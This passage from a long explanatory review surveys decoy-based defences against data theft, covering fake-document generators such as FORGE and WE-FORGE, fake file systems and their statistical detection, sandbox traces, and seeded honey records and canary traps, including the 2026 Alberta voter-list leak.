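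Knobbe called this a deception pool. It works without an alarm, so it still helps when nobody notices the break-in. Researchers at Symantec found that attacks using previously unknown software flaws went undiscovered for 312 days on average. Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better 'Canary Trap'* presents a later version of the system as an improved canary trap, but that term usually means tracing a leak through marked copies, and these fakes don't identify anybody.

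Each fake must be similar enough to the original for an expert to take it seriously, but different enough to be useless. Hu and colleagues pointed out that swapping a few synonyms protects nothing. If a copy changes "battery" to "giraffe", however, a thief will quickly see that it is fake.

### Concept graphs and ontologies

FORGE first turns the text into a network of concepts with two kinds of link, which Han, Molinaro and colleagues describe in *Generating Fake Documents using Probabilistic Logic Graphs*. One kind joins concepts that occur close together in the text, and the other joins concepts with related meanings. FORGE then uses a measure called "meta-centrality" to find the concepts that matter most across both kinds of link, and replaces some of them.

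The replacements come from an ontology, a structured catalogue of the concepts in a field and how they relate. *Randomized Generation of Adversary-Aware Fake Knowledge Graphs to Combat Intellectual Property Theft* (Kang, Molinaro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patent for an iron-based powder. Changing "iron" to "zinc" keeps the sentence plausible because the two metals are similarly malleable, but zinc is more reactive.

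The company's own engineers still need to find the real document, so FORGE puts a message authentication code in every version. Only someone with the key can tell which version is genuine. The Columbia group hid similar keyed codes in its PDFs.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested FORGE on 20 people and reported that its fakes were highly believable. But FORGE needs good ontologies, which are expensive and don't exist for many fields. In *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that FORGE also chooses which concepts to replace before checking whether they have good replacements, may replace a concept with the same word every time, and may produce fakes that differ very little from one another. Their own system, WE-FORGE, also led by Subrahmanian, is meant to fix all of these problems.

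### How WE-FORGE picks its words

WE-FORGE replaces the ontology with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Abdibayev and colleagues trained their embeddings on 10,000 computer science patents, which took about 40 hours on one graphics card. They kept only the nouns and sorted them into 1,000 clusters. Any noun can then replace another in its cluster.

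These clusters are poorly separated. The researchers chose 1,000 clusters because that number gave the best silhouette score, which measures cluster separation on a scale from −1 to 1. That score was only 0.0124, so the average word was hardly any closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

The system then scores how important each noun is to the document:

TF-IDF = (occurrences in the document) × log(documents in the collection / documents containing the word)

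A word scores highly if it is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. WE-FORGE sorts the nouns by score into 20 equal bins and replaces words only from bins 14 to 19. The researchers considered words in the lower bins too unimportant to replace. They left the top bin, the highest-scoring 5 percent of the nouns, correct in every fake because they thought those words were so important that a thief would notice a change.

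Finally, an optimisation program chooses the replacements for all the fakes together. It makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (distance to the replacement × importance of the original word) − λ × diversity

The sum favours replacements close to the original. Diversity counts how often two fakes differ in whether they change a given word, and λ sets its weight. Without further rules the program might change almost nothing, so each fake must contain at least four replacements whose distances add up to a set minimum. The program must also change each eligible word in at least two fakes.

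### One sentence through the system

For example, a battery patent might contain the sentence "A coating of alumina stops the separator from shrinking when the electrolyte overheats." In this example, the patent is about separators, so "separator" falls in the top bin, and "coating" is too common to qualify. That leaves "alumina", with an importance of 6, and "electrolyte", with an importance of 4. The candidates for "alumina" are silica (at a distance of 0.2), zirconia (0.3) and titania (0.5). Those for "electrolyte" are solvent (0.25) and polymer (0.45).

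If the program must change both words and reach a total distance of at least 0.4, the lowest-cost choice is silica and solvent, with a total distance of 0.45 and a cost of 0.2 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.2. The fake sentence is then "A coating of silica stops the separator from shrinking when the solvent overheats." Raising the minimum distance to 0.5 would replace silica with zirconia.

However, silica-coated separators exist, and they resist shrinking too, so a thief who followed this fake might end up with a good battery. Distance between embeddings reflects how people use words, and two materials that do the same job tend to appear in the same sentences. Setting a minimum distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the altered design will fail. WE-FORGE lets the document's author reject a suggestion and choose another candidate or type in a new word. An author who knows which substitution would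 ruin the design can fix the problem this way, though the process is then less automated.

The method used so far is the "explicit" version of WE-FORGE. The "implicit" version decides only which words to change, using the average distance to each word's candidates, and then draws the replacement at random. This makes the calculation much smaller and the result harder to predict. But the paper gives two formulas for the draw. According to the first, the probability of choosing candidate c′ to replace c is

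e^dist(c, c′) / Σ e^dist(c, c″)

where the sum runs over all the candidates c″. According to the second, it is

1 − dist(c, c′) / Σ dist(c, c″)

The first favours distant words and the second favours close ones. The second also isn't a probability distribution as written, because for n candidates the values add up to n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 to correct this gives the following for "alumina":

| Candidate | Distance | First formula | Second formula |
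|---|---|---|---|
| silica | 0.2 | 29% | 40% |
| zirconia | 0.3 | 32% | 35% |
| titania | 0.5 | 39% | 25% |

Abdibayev and colleagues defend the first formula on the grounds that the program has already favoured words whose candidates are close on average. They don't explain the second, so a reader can't tell whether the fakes in their experiment tended to use plausible replacements or wrong ones.

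The paper also claims to prove that its optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof rewrites the problem as an integer linear program, a general type of problem that is NP-hard. But easy problems can also be written as integer linear programs, so the rewriting shows only that software for integer programs can solve this one. A valid proof would show that a solver for the new problem could also solve a problem already known to be hard, as Kang and colleagues do for their own system. The error matters little in practice, since the implicit version produced 50 fakes of a patent in 12 seconds or less.

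### The patent study

Abdibayev and colleagues tested WE-FORGE on ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents. For each patent, judges saw the original and 12 fakes and ranked the three versions they thought most likely to be real. Each field had ten judges, all workers with a "Master" rating on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The three judges with the best scores received a bonus. For each computer science patent, all 12 fakes came from WE-FORGE, six from each of the system's two versions. For each chemistry patent, six came from FORGE and six from WE-FORGE, because an ontology was available in that field.

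In computer science, the paid judges picked the original as their first choice 23 percent of the time. Ten graduate students in the subject repeated the test and picked it 31 percent of the time. A judge choosing at random among the 13 documents would pick it 7.7 percent of the time, a figure the paper doesn't include, so the paid judges did three times as well as chance and the students four times as well. Abdibayev and colleagues conclude that the fakes are "highly believable", pointing out that 45 percent of the paid judges' first choices were fakes from the implicit version. But there were six of those fakes and only one original, so each implicit fake attracted 7.5 percent of first choices on average, about a third as many as the original.

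In the chemistry test, the judges' first choice was the original in about 12 of 100 cases. The table gives this as 0.040 because it divides every count by the total for all three choices. Dividing 0.040 by the first-choice total of 0.334 gives about 12 percent. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The original was among the judges' top three choices in 34 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent expected by chance, so they probably noticed some difference between the originals and the fakes.

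The chemistry fakes may not be better than the computer science ones. No chemistry students took the test, and the paid judges may have known less chemistry. The comparison between WE-FORGE and FORGE is more convincing, since each system supplied six fakes per patent. WE-FORGE's fakes received 53 percent of first choices, and FORGE's received 35 percent.

The judges did clearly better than chance, but the fakes could still be a real deterrent when a design is expensive to build. Suppose a thief can find out whether a design is right only by building it, and works down the paid judges' ranking before trying the rest at random. The thief would have to build about 5.5 designs on average, or about 4.8 using the students' ranking, compared with seven in random order.

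The judges spent about a minute on each version, or a minute and a half for the students, and a thief's experts would take longer. On the other hand, the originals were public patents, so a judge could have found the real one by pasting a sentence into a search engine, which wouldn't be possible with a secret design.

### Tests by other groups

Hu and colleagues tested WE-FORGE the same way as their own blank-filling system. Their students found the original among three WE-FORGE fakes 88 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the fakes from their language model. WE-FORGE replaces one noun at a time without regard to the surrounding words, and the mistakes Hu and colleagues quote are easy to spot. "President Joe Biden" became "President Joe Trump", and one technical abstract ended up with the phrase "a sparse representation in the sparsity".

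Hu and colleagues were testing a competitor, WE-FORGE, on short texts that were easy to compare, and without an author to correct its bad suggestions. Even so, the students' ratings show that WE-FORGE poorly controls the balance between plausible and wrong. The students rated how much important content each fake changed, and their ratings were spread almost evenly over the four possible answers, from "inadequate" to "excessive".

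*EDGE* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system, which groups the words of a document by meaning and replaces the word at the centre of each group with a close neighbour. The system makes five versions and keeps the one with the highest readability score. This score combines three standard formulas that estimate how much schooling a reader needs. A higher score means a harder text, so the system keeps the least readable version, the opposite of what Li and colleagues intend.

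Twenty students labelled EDGE's fakes and real documents as authentic or deceptive. The average scores for two sets of texts, 0.503 and 0.528, suggest that the students accepted about half the fakes. Li and colleagues don't report how many real documents the students accepted, so the scores don't show how well they could tell fakes from real documents. The students also never saw a fake in the same folder as its original. The test therefore suits a single honeyfile better than a FORGE collection, because a thief who steals a collection has all the versions and can compare them.

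### Equations and diagrams

FORGE and WE-FORGE change only the text. If "alumina" becomes "silica" in a paragraph but a diagram is still labelled "alumina", a thief can tell the document is fake. Han and colleagues address this by representing the whole document as one graph. A symbol that appears in a sentence, an equation and a flowchart is a single point in the graph, so changing it once changes it everywhere. The graph can also record uncertainty, such as a scanned digit being a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. Rules for each kind of content exclude obvious nonsense, such as a decision box in a flowchart with only one exit.

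The worked example comes from a patent on network equipment. The original contains the expression (vt + vu) × sn × 100, where vt and vu are amounts of two kinds of network traffic. The fake changes this to (ur + vu²) × rt + 1000. Renaming vt and sn does not mislead the thief, because a formula works the same whatever its symbols are called. The other changes make the formula wrong, but an engineer could catch the mistake of squaring vu without knowing the invention. If ur and vu are both amounts of data, adding one to the square of the other is like adding metres to square metres.

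*Generating Realistic Fake Equations in Order to Reduce Intellectual Property Theft*, by Xiong, Ramachandran and colleagues, describes a program that replaces individual symbols or numbers in an equation. Each change carries a penalty, and the program looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies a list of constraints. Units must match on both sides, the equation must stay the same type, and its terms must agree with the rest of the document. If the original equation was fitted to data, the fake must fit similar data about as well while making different predictions.

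One example in the paper is an equation that predicts the productivity of concrete work from six factors. The original begins 1.31Tp + 1.75Va, and one of the fakes begins 2.3924Tp + 0.0511Va. As printed, every coefficient in the original has two decimal places, while nearly all those in the ten fakes have four, so a thief could pick out the original without knowing anything about concrete.

Xiong and colleagues showed 50 people 20 equations, each with ten fakes, and say that the program deceived most of them. Someone guessing among the 11 versions would pick a fake 91 percent of the time. Even judges who found the original 40 percent of the time, more than four times the chance rate, would still be deceived in most cases.

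### Thieves who compare the versions

Comparing the versions word by word would probably expose the original among the fakes made by Hu and colleagues, and it should work against WE-FORGE too. By default, WE-FORGE makes four fakes and changes each eligible word in at least two of them. It should change a word in more than two only when a fake would otherwise have too few changes, because the optimization penalizes further replacements and its diversity term is highest when half the fakes change a word. The true word then appears in three of the five versions, the original and two fakes, so taking the most common word at each point recovers the original text.

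Changing every word in every fake, with a different replacement each time, would prevent this. WE-FORGE's diversity term discourages that, because it rewards fakes for differing in which words they change but not in the replacements they use. Even if every word were changed, the thief could measure how much each version differs from the others. If the fakes are all small variations on the real document, the real one will tend to differ least from the rest.

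Han and colleagues designed their system to resist this attack. It requires the distance between any two versions, including the original, to fall within the same range, so no version is much more central than the rest. They tested it on ten patents, converting the originals into graphs by hand. Ten judges with advanced computer science degrees each saw the original and nine fakes.

The judges' first choice was a fake 96 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for guessing. Their top three choices missed the original 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for guessing. Han and colleagues suggest that the fakes work very well or that the judges kept repeating the same mistake. Either way, something about the originals seems to have led the judges to reject them. A thief who learned of this could start with the seven versions that a judge left out of the top three. Each of those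 would have a 12 percent chance of being real, slightly better than the 10 percent chance from guessing.

Kang and colleagues consider a thief who also knows how the program works. The documents in their study are knowledge graphs, collections of simple statements such as "the USA exports to Egypt". Suppose a program makes each fake by adding or removing one statement, and the thief finds three versions with nine, ten and eleven statements. Only the version with ten is one change away from both of the others, so it must be the original.

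To rule this out, they require that every version in the set K could equally well have been the starting point:

Pr[program produces K from Kᵢ] = Pr[program produces K from Kⱼ], for every i and j

Their program starts with a fixed list of candidate graphs and links any two whose distance is within the permitted range. It finds the largest group in which every graph is linked to every other, sets that group aside and repeats the search on the rest until it finds the group containing the original. It then picks the fakes at random from that group. Each graph belongs to only one group, so the program would have used the same group whichever member had been the original.

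The guarantee covers only what a thief can learn from the procedure. A thief can still use knowledge of the world to rule out fakes. Kang and colleagues note that a graph in which Indonesia takes military action against the United States is easy to reject. The guarantee also assumes that the list of candidates doesn't help reveal the original. In their experiment, the 50 candidates seem to have been made by randomly changing the original, so a thief with the whole list could again look for the graph in the middle.

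Ten judges each took 66 tests, in which they tried to pick the original document from ten versions. They chose correctly 13.2 percent of the time, slightly above the 10 percent expected by chance. Each test included three fakes close to the original, three at a medium distance and three far away. The close fakes drew 243 of the wrong first choices, the medium ones 186 and the distant ones 144. An individual close fake was therefore almost as likely as the original to be a judge's first choice, and a distant one a little over half as likely. This is the most direct measurement of the trade-off between making a fake plausible and making it wrong.

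These studies used different numbers of fakes, so their success rates are hard to compare directly. The last column of this table divides how often judges chose the original by how often they chose an average fake, so perfect fakes would score 1.

| Fakes | Versions | Chance | Original chosen first | Original compared with an average fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WE-FORGE, computer science, paid judges | 13 | 7.7% | 23% | 3.6 |
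| WE-FORGE, computer science, students | 13 | 7.7% | 31% | 5.4 |
| FORGE and WE-FORGE, chemistry | 13 | 7.7% | 12% | 1.6 |
| WE-FORGE, tested by Hu and colleagues | 4 | 25% | 88% | 22 |
| Language model, Hu and colleagues | 4 | 25% | 66% | 5.8 |
| Logic graphs, Han and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge graphs, Kang and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 13.2% | 1.4 |

The knowledge graphs did well partly because each had about ten links and no prose, so the judges had little to examine and no awkward sentences to notice.

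### Surprisal, and a thief with a language model

Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Psycholinguistics-inspired Method to Counter IP Theft Using Fake Documents*, tackle the awkward sentences with a system called SbFAKE. It uses surprisal, a measure from research on how people process language:

surprisal = −log₂ Pr(word | the words before it)

A word with a 1 in 8 chance of coming next has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about 10. If "alumina" scores 3 bits in its sentence and "silica" scores 4, the swap will probably go unnoticed, but a word that scores 20 would stand out to a reader. SbFAKE has explicit and implicit versions, like WE-FORGE, and uses optimisation to choose the replacements. Denisenko and colleagues report that it deceived people better than the best earlier system, and that replacements worked best when their surprisal was similar to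 the original word's.

This should also help against a thief who uses a language model, since such models predict words and can immediately flag an unlikely one. But the thief's model may be more capable than the defender's. In a sentence about magnetic powder, a small model might rate "zinc" as likely as "iron", while a better one would rate "iron" higher because zinc isn't magnetic.

The judges in the WE-FORGE, EDGE, logic graph, knowledge graph and Hu et al. studies were all people, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current AI model would detect the fakes. A model would probably catch most of the errors quoted above, including the mismatched units and the sparsity sentence. It could also compare the versions, check each against published research and search the rest of the stolen files. A purchase order for two tonnes of alumina in those files, for example, would show which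 battery coating was real.

A model would have much more trouble with facts that only the company knows. If a process works at 640 degrees and fails at 655, and nobody has published either result, a model can't tell from general knowledge which temperature is real. A fake that changes the temperature is therefore plausible but wrong. WE-FORGE can't make this change because it replaces only nouns, not numbers.

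A fair test would give a current model the original and 12 fakes of an unpublished design and compare how often it picks the original first with the 7.7 percent expected by chance. The patents from the earlier studies would be unsuitable because the originals may be in the model's training data.

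## Fake file systems and the statistics of file metadata

An intruder sees a directory listing before reading any document. The listing shows metadata, which is information about each file such as its name, size, owner and dates. A program can collect the metadata for a whole disk in minutes and check whether the machine looks like one that people use. If it doesn't, the intruder may leave before reading any of the text that systems like FORGE are designed to make plausible.

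### Rowe's comparison of fake and real machines

Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, built a fake file system and a program to detect it. *Automatic Detection of Fake File Systems* (Rowe, 2005) gives two uses for the detector, testing honeypots and judging whether the files on a captured enemy computer are genuine. The fake file system, FDir, was a website that imitated the directory listings of a Windows machine. An earlier version used invented names like "horcalp", but a whole directory of them looked suspicious, so FDir took its names from the school's web pages.

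The detection program computes 28 measures for each directory and everything beneath it. Eight are simple ones, such as the number of files, the depth of the directory and the number of names that are English words. The other 20 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of five features: name length, file size, modification date, time of day and the number of parts in a name. To compare two machines on one measure, the program divides the difference between their means by their combined spread:

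(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If file names average 9 characters on one machine with a standard deviation of 3, and 13 characters on the other with a standard deviation of 4, the score is 4/5, or 0.8 (ignoring the sign). The overall score is the average over all 28 measures.

FDir scored 1.59 in a comparison with five real machines. Two of the five ran Windows, and they differed from each other by only 0.13. FDir's earliest modification date was much too early and accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. FDir also had too many files per directory and too many English names. Rowe writes that the fake's standard deviations and maxima were generally too small, but by the sign convention in the paper's table, most were too large, so following the text to improve the fake would probably have made it worse.

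The score of 0.13 was also a harsh standard, because real machines usually differ from each other much more. Rowe later compared two fakes with ten real machines running Windows, Unix, Linux and Mac in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Honeypot Counter-Counterdeception*. The program now had 36 measures and also recorded how much each one varied between directories, giving 72 numbers per machine. The variation matters because a disk with exactly 16 files in every directory looks wrong even if 16 is a normal average.

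| Machine | Average difference from the real machines | Difference from the closest real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ten real machines | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| NFDir, an improved FDir | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| RDir, with invented names | 1.50 | 1.23 |

These figures come from Rowe's table of paired comparisons, although the paper's text gives 0.86 for the average difference between real machines. Rowe considers NFDir's extra 0.3 hardly perceptible to a user, but a program could use the last column to detect the fakes. A rule that flags any machine differing by more than 0.8 from every other real machine would flag both fakes and none of the ten real machines. The fakes are detectable this way because they resemble no particular kind of computer. The ten real machines all came from one institution, so the threshold might not work elsewhere.

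NFDir's main fault was its mix of file types. Its names came from a web server, so it had too many web pages and too few documents, system files and audiovisual files. Copying a real disk would fix the mix, but a network of honeypots copied from one original would stand out because the machines would be too similar. No two real machines had a difference score below 0.43.

### What a generator has to match

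Ten machines are too few to show what file metadata normally looks like. *A Five-Year Study of File-System Metadata* (Agrawal, Bolosky and colleagues, 2007) reports on 63,398 file systems from the Windows desktops of Microsoft employees who volunteered to run a scanning program between 2000 and 2004.

| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Files per file system | Mean rose from 30,000 to 90,000 |
| File size | Mean rose from 108 to 189 KB; 1 to 1.5% of files were empty |
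| Files in each directory | Median 2; about a quarter of directories had none |
| Subdirectories | About two-thirds of directories had none; 90% had two or fewer |
| Directory depth | Median rose from 5 to 6 levels |
| Extensions | Eight extensions covered over 35% of files |
| Time since creation or last change | Median between 80 and 160 days |
| Modification date earlier than creation date | Mean share of files rose from 66 to 76% |

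The files in the last row have modification dates earlier than their creation dates because Windows sets a copied file's creation date to the time of the copy but keeps the original modification date. Most files on these disks came from somewhere else and had not been changed since. A generator that never lets a modification date precede a creation date will therefore produce a very unusual disk.

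Agrawal and colleagues also found a rule that reproduces the shape of the directory tree. It adds directories one at a time and chooses each one's parent with probability proportional to c(d) + 2, where c(d) is the number of subdirectories d already has. Suppose the root contains A and B, and A contains C. The weights are 4 for the root, 3 for A, and 2 each for B and C, so the next directory goes into the root with probability 4/11 and into B with probability 2/11. The resulting depths match the real ones to within one percentage point, though the researchers don't know why 2 works so well.

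Agrawal, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau used these findings to build Impressions, a generator described in their 2009 paper *Generating Realistic Impressions for File-System Benchmarking*. It builds the tree with the c(d) + 2 rule, then gives each file a size, an extension, a depth and a parent directory. Nearly all the sizes come from a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 9.48 and a standard deviation of 2.46. If these are natural logarithms, the median file is about 13 KB and two-thirds of files are between about 1 and 150 KB. A separate distribution supplies the few files over 512 MB. Across seven measures, the cumulative curves for the generated disks stayed within 6 percentage points of the target on average.

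An intruder would still recognise an Impressions disk at a glance. The program names files and directories with a simple counter, gives about half the files random three-letter extensions, and does not model dates. Its designers wanted to test the speed of storage and search software, which these details hardly affect, so a disk that is realistic enough for their tests can be useless as a decoy.

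The Microsoft figures are also over 20 years old and include system and program files, so they are a poor guide to a folder of office documents. *Towards a set of metrics to guide the generation of fake computer file systems* (Whitham, 2014) reviewed more than 15 surveys and found that file sizes and ages vary with people's jobs. The surveys did not cover how people name files, what text the files contain, or how file dates relate to working hours.

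### Traces of ordinary use

Using a computer leaves traces in much more than its documents. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) studied these traces on sandboxes, the isolated machines on which security companies run suspicious programs. Malicious software that recognises a sandbox can behave harmlessly until the test is over. Most sandboxes are reset to a clean state after each test, so they never accumulate the traces of daily use.

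The researchers collected 44 measures from 270 users' machines and 98 sandbox installations. On average, the users' machines had 34 files on the desktop, compared with 6 in the sandboxes, and 109 files in the recycle bin, compared with 3. Their browsing histories averaged about 28,000 distinct web addresses, compared with 14 in the sandboxes.

They then trained decision trees, which classify a machine through a series of yes-or-no questions, on about half the sandboxes, some fresh installations of Windows and a sample of users' machines. The trees correctly classified 92.86 percent of a test set of 49 other sandboxes and 49 other users' machines, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They misclassified two sandboxes as users' machines and five users' machines as sandboxes. Correcting the most obvious traces would do little to disguise a sandbox. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent even after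 the researchers had removed the most useful remaining measure and retrained the trees 20 times.

The figure may be too high for a sandbox from an unfamiliar company. Fifty of the 98 installations belonged to one search engine. The random split probably put about half of those in the training data and half in the test data, so the trees could have learned to recognize that company's machines.

A defender could fill in plausible numbers, but the numbers have to match the machine's age. The researchers trained a model to estimate age from the traces on users' machines. Its typical error was about 0.9 years on other users' machines and 2.1 years on sandboxes, which usually looked much younger than their stated age. An installation date from three years ago can therefore make a machine look fake if it has only three weeks' worth of traces.

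Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest two remedies that they had not tested. A defender can copy a machine that someone has used, but must remove private information, and the copy gradually goes out of date. Alternatively, a program can age a new machine by installing software and browsing the web with the clock set back. It is unclear how closely this would resemble real use. The problem is smaller for decoy documents on a shared drive, because an intruder who can see only the drive can't count browser cookies or running programs.

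### Names that blend into a folder

When a defender adds one decoy to a real folder, the real files already supply most of these statistics, but the decoy still needs a name that fits. Voris and colleagues took an existing name and added "-final", "-updated" or a date. Timmer and colleagues tried to measure the fit, which they call camouflage. They convert each name into an embedding, as WE-FORGE does with nouns, so that similar names lie close together. Their score is a distance between embeddings, and a low score means good camouflage. The simple version is the distance from the decoy's name to the average of all the names in the folder. The cluster version groups the names and uses the distance to the centre of the nearest group.

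The example folder contains 12 genuine files: "data1.xls" to "data5.xls", four analysis scripts and three reports. A lower cluster score means that a name fits the folder better. "data6.xls" scores 0.060 and "wedding_invites.xls" scores 0.173, so the better fit correctly has the lower score. But the genuine files "report.pdf" (0.220), "testing.r" (0.271) and "reportv1.pdf" (0.275) all score worse than the wedding invitations. An intruder who rejected every name with a score of 0.173 or higher would therefore reject a quarter of the genuine files.

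In the main test, Timmer and colleagues added a file name from an unrelated project to each of 5,000 GitHub directories. On a scale adjusted for each directory, the median cluster score was 0.23 for the original names and 1.0 for the imported ones. The score can clearly detect a name that doesn't belong, but the test did not include names designed to blend in, so it can't show how well a defender could hide a decoy this way. The score also doesn't measure whether a name looks tempting or suspicious to a person.

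Camouflage also conflicts with conspicuousness. The Columbia group's "stolen passwords" file was meant to catch anyone looking for something to steal. A well-camouflaged file is meant for an intruder who wants specific information and distrusts obvious bait. Employees will open a camouflaged file by accident more often, so Timmer and colleagues suggest tolerating some openings, or raising the alarm only when the file leaves the organisation by email.

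### Two hundred files in one minute

Suppose a defender wants a project folder to look two years old, but a script writes 200 documents into it between 14:03 and 14:04 on a Tuesday.

All the files in the folder have creation dates within the same minute, and each file's modification date equals its creation date. The cluster alone would not be suspicious, because forensic research cited by Whitham shows that it usually means someone copied or downloaded the files together. But copied files keep their older modification dates. By another rule Whitham lists, matching dates mean that nobody has edited the file since creating it or copied it from another disk. The dates therefore imply that someone wrote a new document every 0.3 seconds for a minute.

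The defender can make the files look like copies by giving them random modification dates from the previous two years. But if the office works from 7:30 to 19:30, Monday to Friday, about 129 of the 200 edits would fall outside those hours, which make up only 60 of the 168 in a week.

Restricting the dates to working hours fixes this, but many document formats also store an author, an organisation and a revision history inside the file. If the script left these fields unchanged, all 200 documents may have the same author and no earlier revisions. The sizes may be wrong too, since a script that writes about a page each time produces files of nearly equal size. If it put 20 files in each of ten folders, the number of files per folder doesn't vary, which Rowe's extra 36 numbers would show.

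The copying also needs an explanation. If the company moved to a new server that Tuesday, other folders should show the same date. If an intruder arrives a month later and nobody has edited anything since the move, the folder can pass for an archive but not an active project.

The rules about creation dates apply to Windows. On Unix systems, the "ctime" date also changes when someone alters a file's owner or permissions, so a checker that treats it as the creation date will give wrong results.

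### Plausible values in impossible combinations

After all these repairs, every column in the listing may look normal on its own. Now suppose someone takes the listing of a real folder and shuffles the dates among the files, then the sizes, then the editors' names. The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each column stay exactly the same, so no comparison of those figures can detect the change. But the rows may no longer make sense:

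| File | Last edited | Last editor | Size | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget_v2.xlsx | 12 March 2024 | Maria | 48 KB | Maria joined in June 2024 |
| budget_v1.xlsx | 9 September 2024 | Tom | 51 KB | Edited six months after version 2 |
| minutes_14_May_2024.docx | 2 May 2024 | Tom | 22 KB | Finished before the meeting |
| site_tour.mp4 | 20 June 2024 | Maria | 3 KB | Far too small for a video tour |

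Such errors are common when a program chooses each value separately. If Maria joined halfway through the folder's two-year history and the dates are random, about half the files she supposedly edited will be dated before she joined. Even a generator that gets 99 percent of files right has an 87 percent chance of producing at least one impossible file among 200 (1 − 0.99^200).

One odd file proves little, because real folders contain odd files too. Maria could own a file from before her time because she inherited it, so the last editor is better evidence than the owner. Tom may have gone back to correct the old budget. Computer clocks can be wrong, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that programs can change file dates. An intruder would need to know how many oddities a genuine folder of this kind contains. A folder with none might also look strange, since Whitham expects a realistic one to include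 duplicates, old versions and some corrupted files.

Rowe recognised this problem in 2005, noting that a file system has too many relationships for anyone to fake them all. As a partial solution, Rowe took the names for each fake directory from a single real one, so that they would at least suit one another. FDir also contained deliberate mismatches, such as a picture of a weather satellite in a directory for intrusion-detection software. Rowe hoped these would intrigue spies, who look for unexpected connections. *Finding Anomalous and Suspicious Files from Directory Metadata on a Large Corpus* (Rowe and Garfinkel, 2012) describes a tool that finds individual odd files by comparing groups of related ones, using only directory information.

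Impressions handles one relationship of this kind, the one between the number of files, their sizes and the total space used. The program draws extra file sizes and swaps them in until the total is within 5 percent of the target and the distribution still has the right shape. In a test with 1,000 files and a target well above the expected total, this worked in 18 of 20 attempts. But the method needs a formula for each rule, and the files in an office follow a great many rules.

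Simulating events in order is probably easier. The program simulates employees being hired and then creating, editing and copying files, and it records the dates as it goes. This prevents an employee from editing a budget before being hired. The c(d) + 2 rule already builds directory trees one step at a time. The simulation also has to pass its dates and events to whatever writes the text, or a memo from March may mention a decision that the company made in June.

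## Honey records in databases and customer lists

A list of names and addresses needs much less fake data than a whole disk, because the thief sees only rows in a table. Companies that rent out mailing lists for a single use have long added a few invented people whose mail goes to the company. If a second brochure arrives for one of them, the client has used the list again without paying. Spitzner's article for Symantec mentions an older, similar trick, in which mapmakers drew false towns and roads to find out whether competitors were copying their maps. A shared false road suggests copying because two firms that survey the same valley are very unlikely to invent the same one, whereas their real roads would match anyway.

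Honey records, often called seeds, don't have to attract a thief, because anyone who copies the whole table takes them too. If the thief then publishes only part of the list, the chance that it includes a seed depends on the number of seeds rather than their share of the list. A random 5 percent of the rows has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of 20 seeds. With 100 seeds, the chance is over 99 percent, whether the list has ten thousand rows or three million.

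When mail arrives at a seed address from a mailing list, the mail itself is the alert. Database software can also send an alert whenever a query returns a fake row, but a monthly report that reads every row will trigger it too, just as backup programs trigger alerts on honeyfiles.

### Canary traps and the Alberta voter list

If each recipient gets different fakes, a leaked copy also shows whose it was. The novelist Tom Clancy called this a "canary trap" in *Patriot Games* (1987), though intelligence agencies were already using the method. In the novel, a secret report exists in 96 numbered copies. Each summary paragraph has six versions, and every copy has a different mixture of them. The hero expects to identify the leaked copy once a reporter quotes two or three of the paragraphs. Two would usually not be enough, because they allow only 36 combinations for 96 copies, but three allow 216.

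A trap that gives each recipient a different version fails if they can get someone else's. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent each Tesla employee a slightly different email to find out who was leaking. The company's general counsel then forwarded one version to the staff, which gave any leaker a copy that would not identify them.

A canary trap worked on a much larger scale in Alberta, Canada, in April 2026. Elections Alberta, the province's election agency, gives political parties its list of voters and adds unique fake names and numbers to each copy, according to the Western Standard. The list holds the names, addresses, phone numbers and voter numbers of about 2.9 million people, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta (2026). The Centurion Project, a group that campaigns for Alberta to leave Canada, put voters' names and addresses in an online database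 that anyone who signed up could search. The database stayed up for days before a judge ordered the group to take it down, Global News reported. The agency used the fake entries to trace the data to the copy belonging to the Republican Party of Alberta, which it named in *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026).

This identified a copy but not a person. The party told the Western Standard that it had given vendors access to the list for party business, as the law allows. Elections Alberta's next task, according to its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer*, was to learn who else had received the list or seen it through either organisation. If the party had planted different fakes in each vendor's copy, they might also have shown which vendor the list had leaked through.

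The fake records were also useless until somebody looked for them. The Tyee's *Alberta Voters Data Breach Very Bad* (2026) reports that the journalist Jen Gerson had alerted the agency weeks earlier, and that the agency said legislation had prevented a timely investigation. Gerson argues that anyone could have settled the matter by signing up for the database and running a few searches. A fake phone number that rang at the agency might have given an earlier warning, but only if the group had called it.

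Two parties that compared copies issued on the same day could find every unique fake, since real voters appear in both. The owner can prevent this by giving each fake to several parties. If each of 40 fakes goes to a random half of the parties, any two parties will share about ten, which they can't detect by comparing their lists. If they publish only the matching rows, those ten remain, and an innocent third party has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding all ten.

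The only visible trace of a stolen dataset may be a machine-learning model trained on it, which leaves no rows to search. Some researchers therefore alter a few records in each recipient's copy so that a model trained on that copy responds to certain inputs in a recognisable way. Models that honest recipients train on their copies would also respond this way.

### Estimating which recipient is guilty

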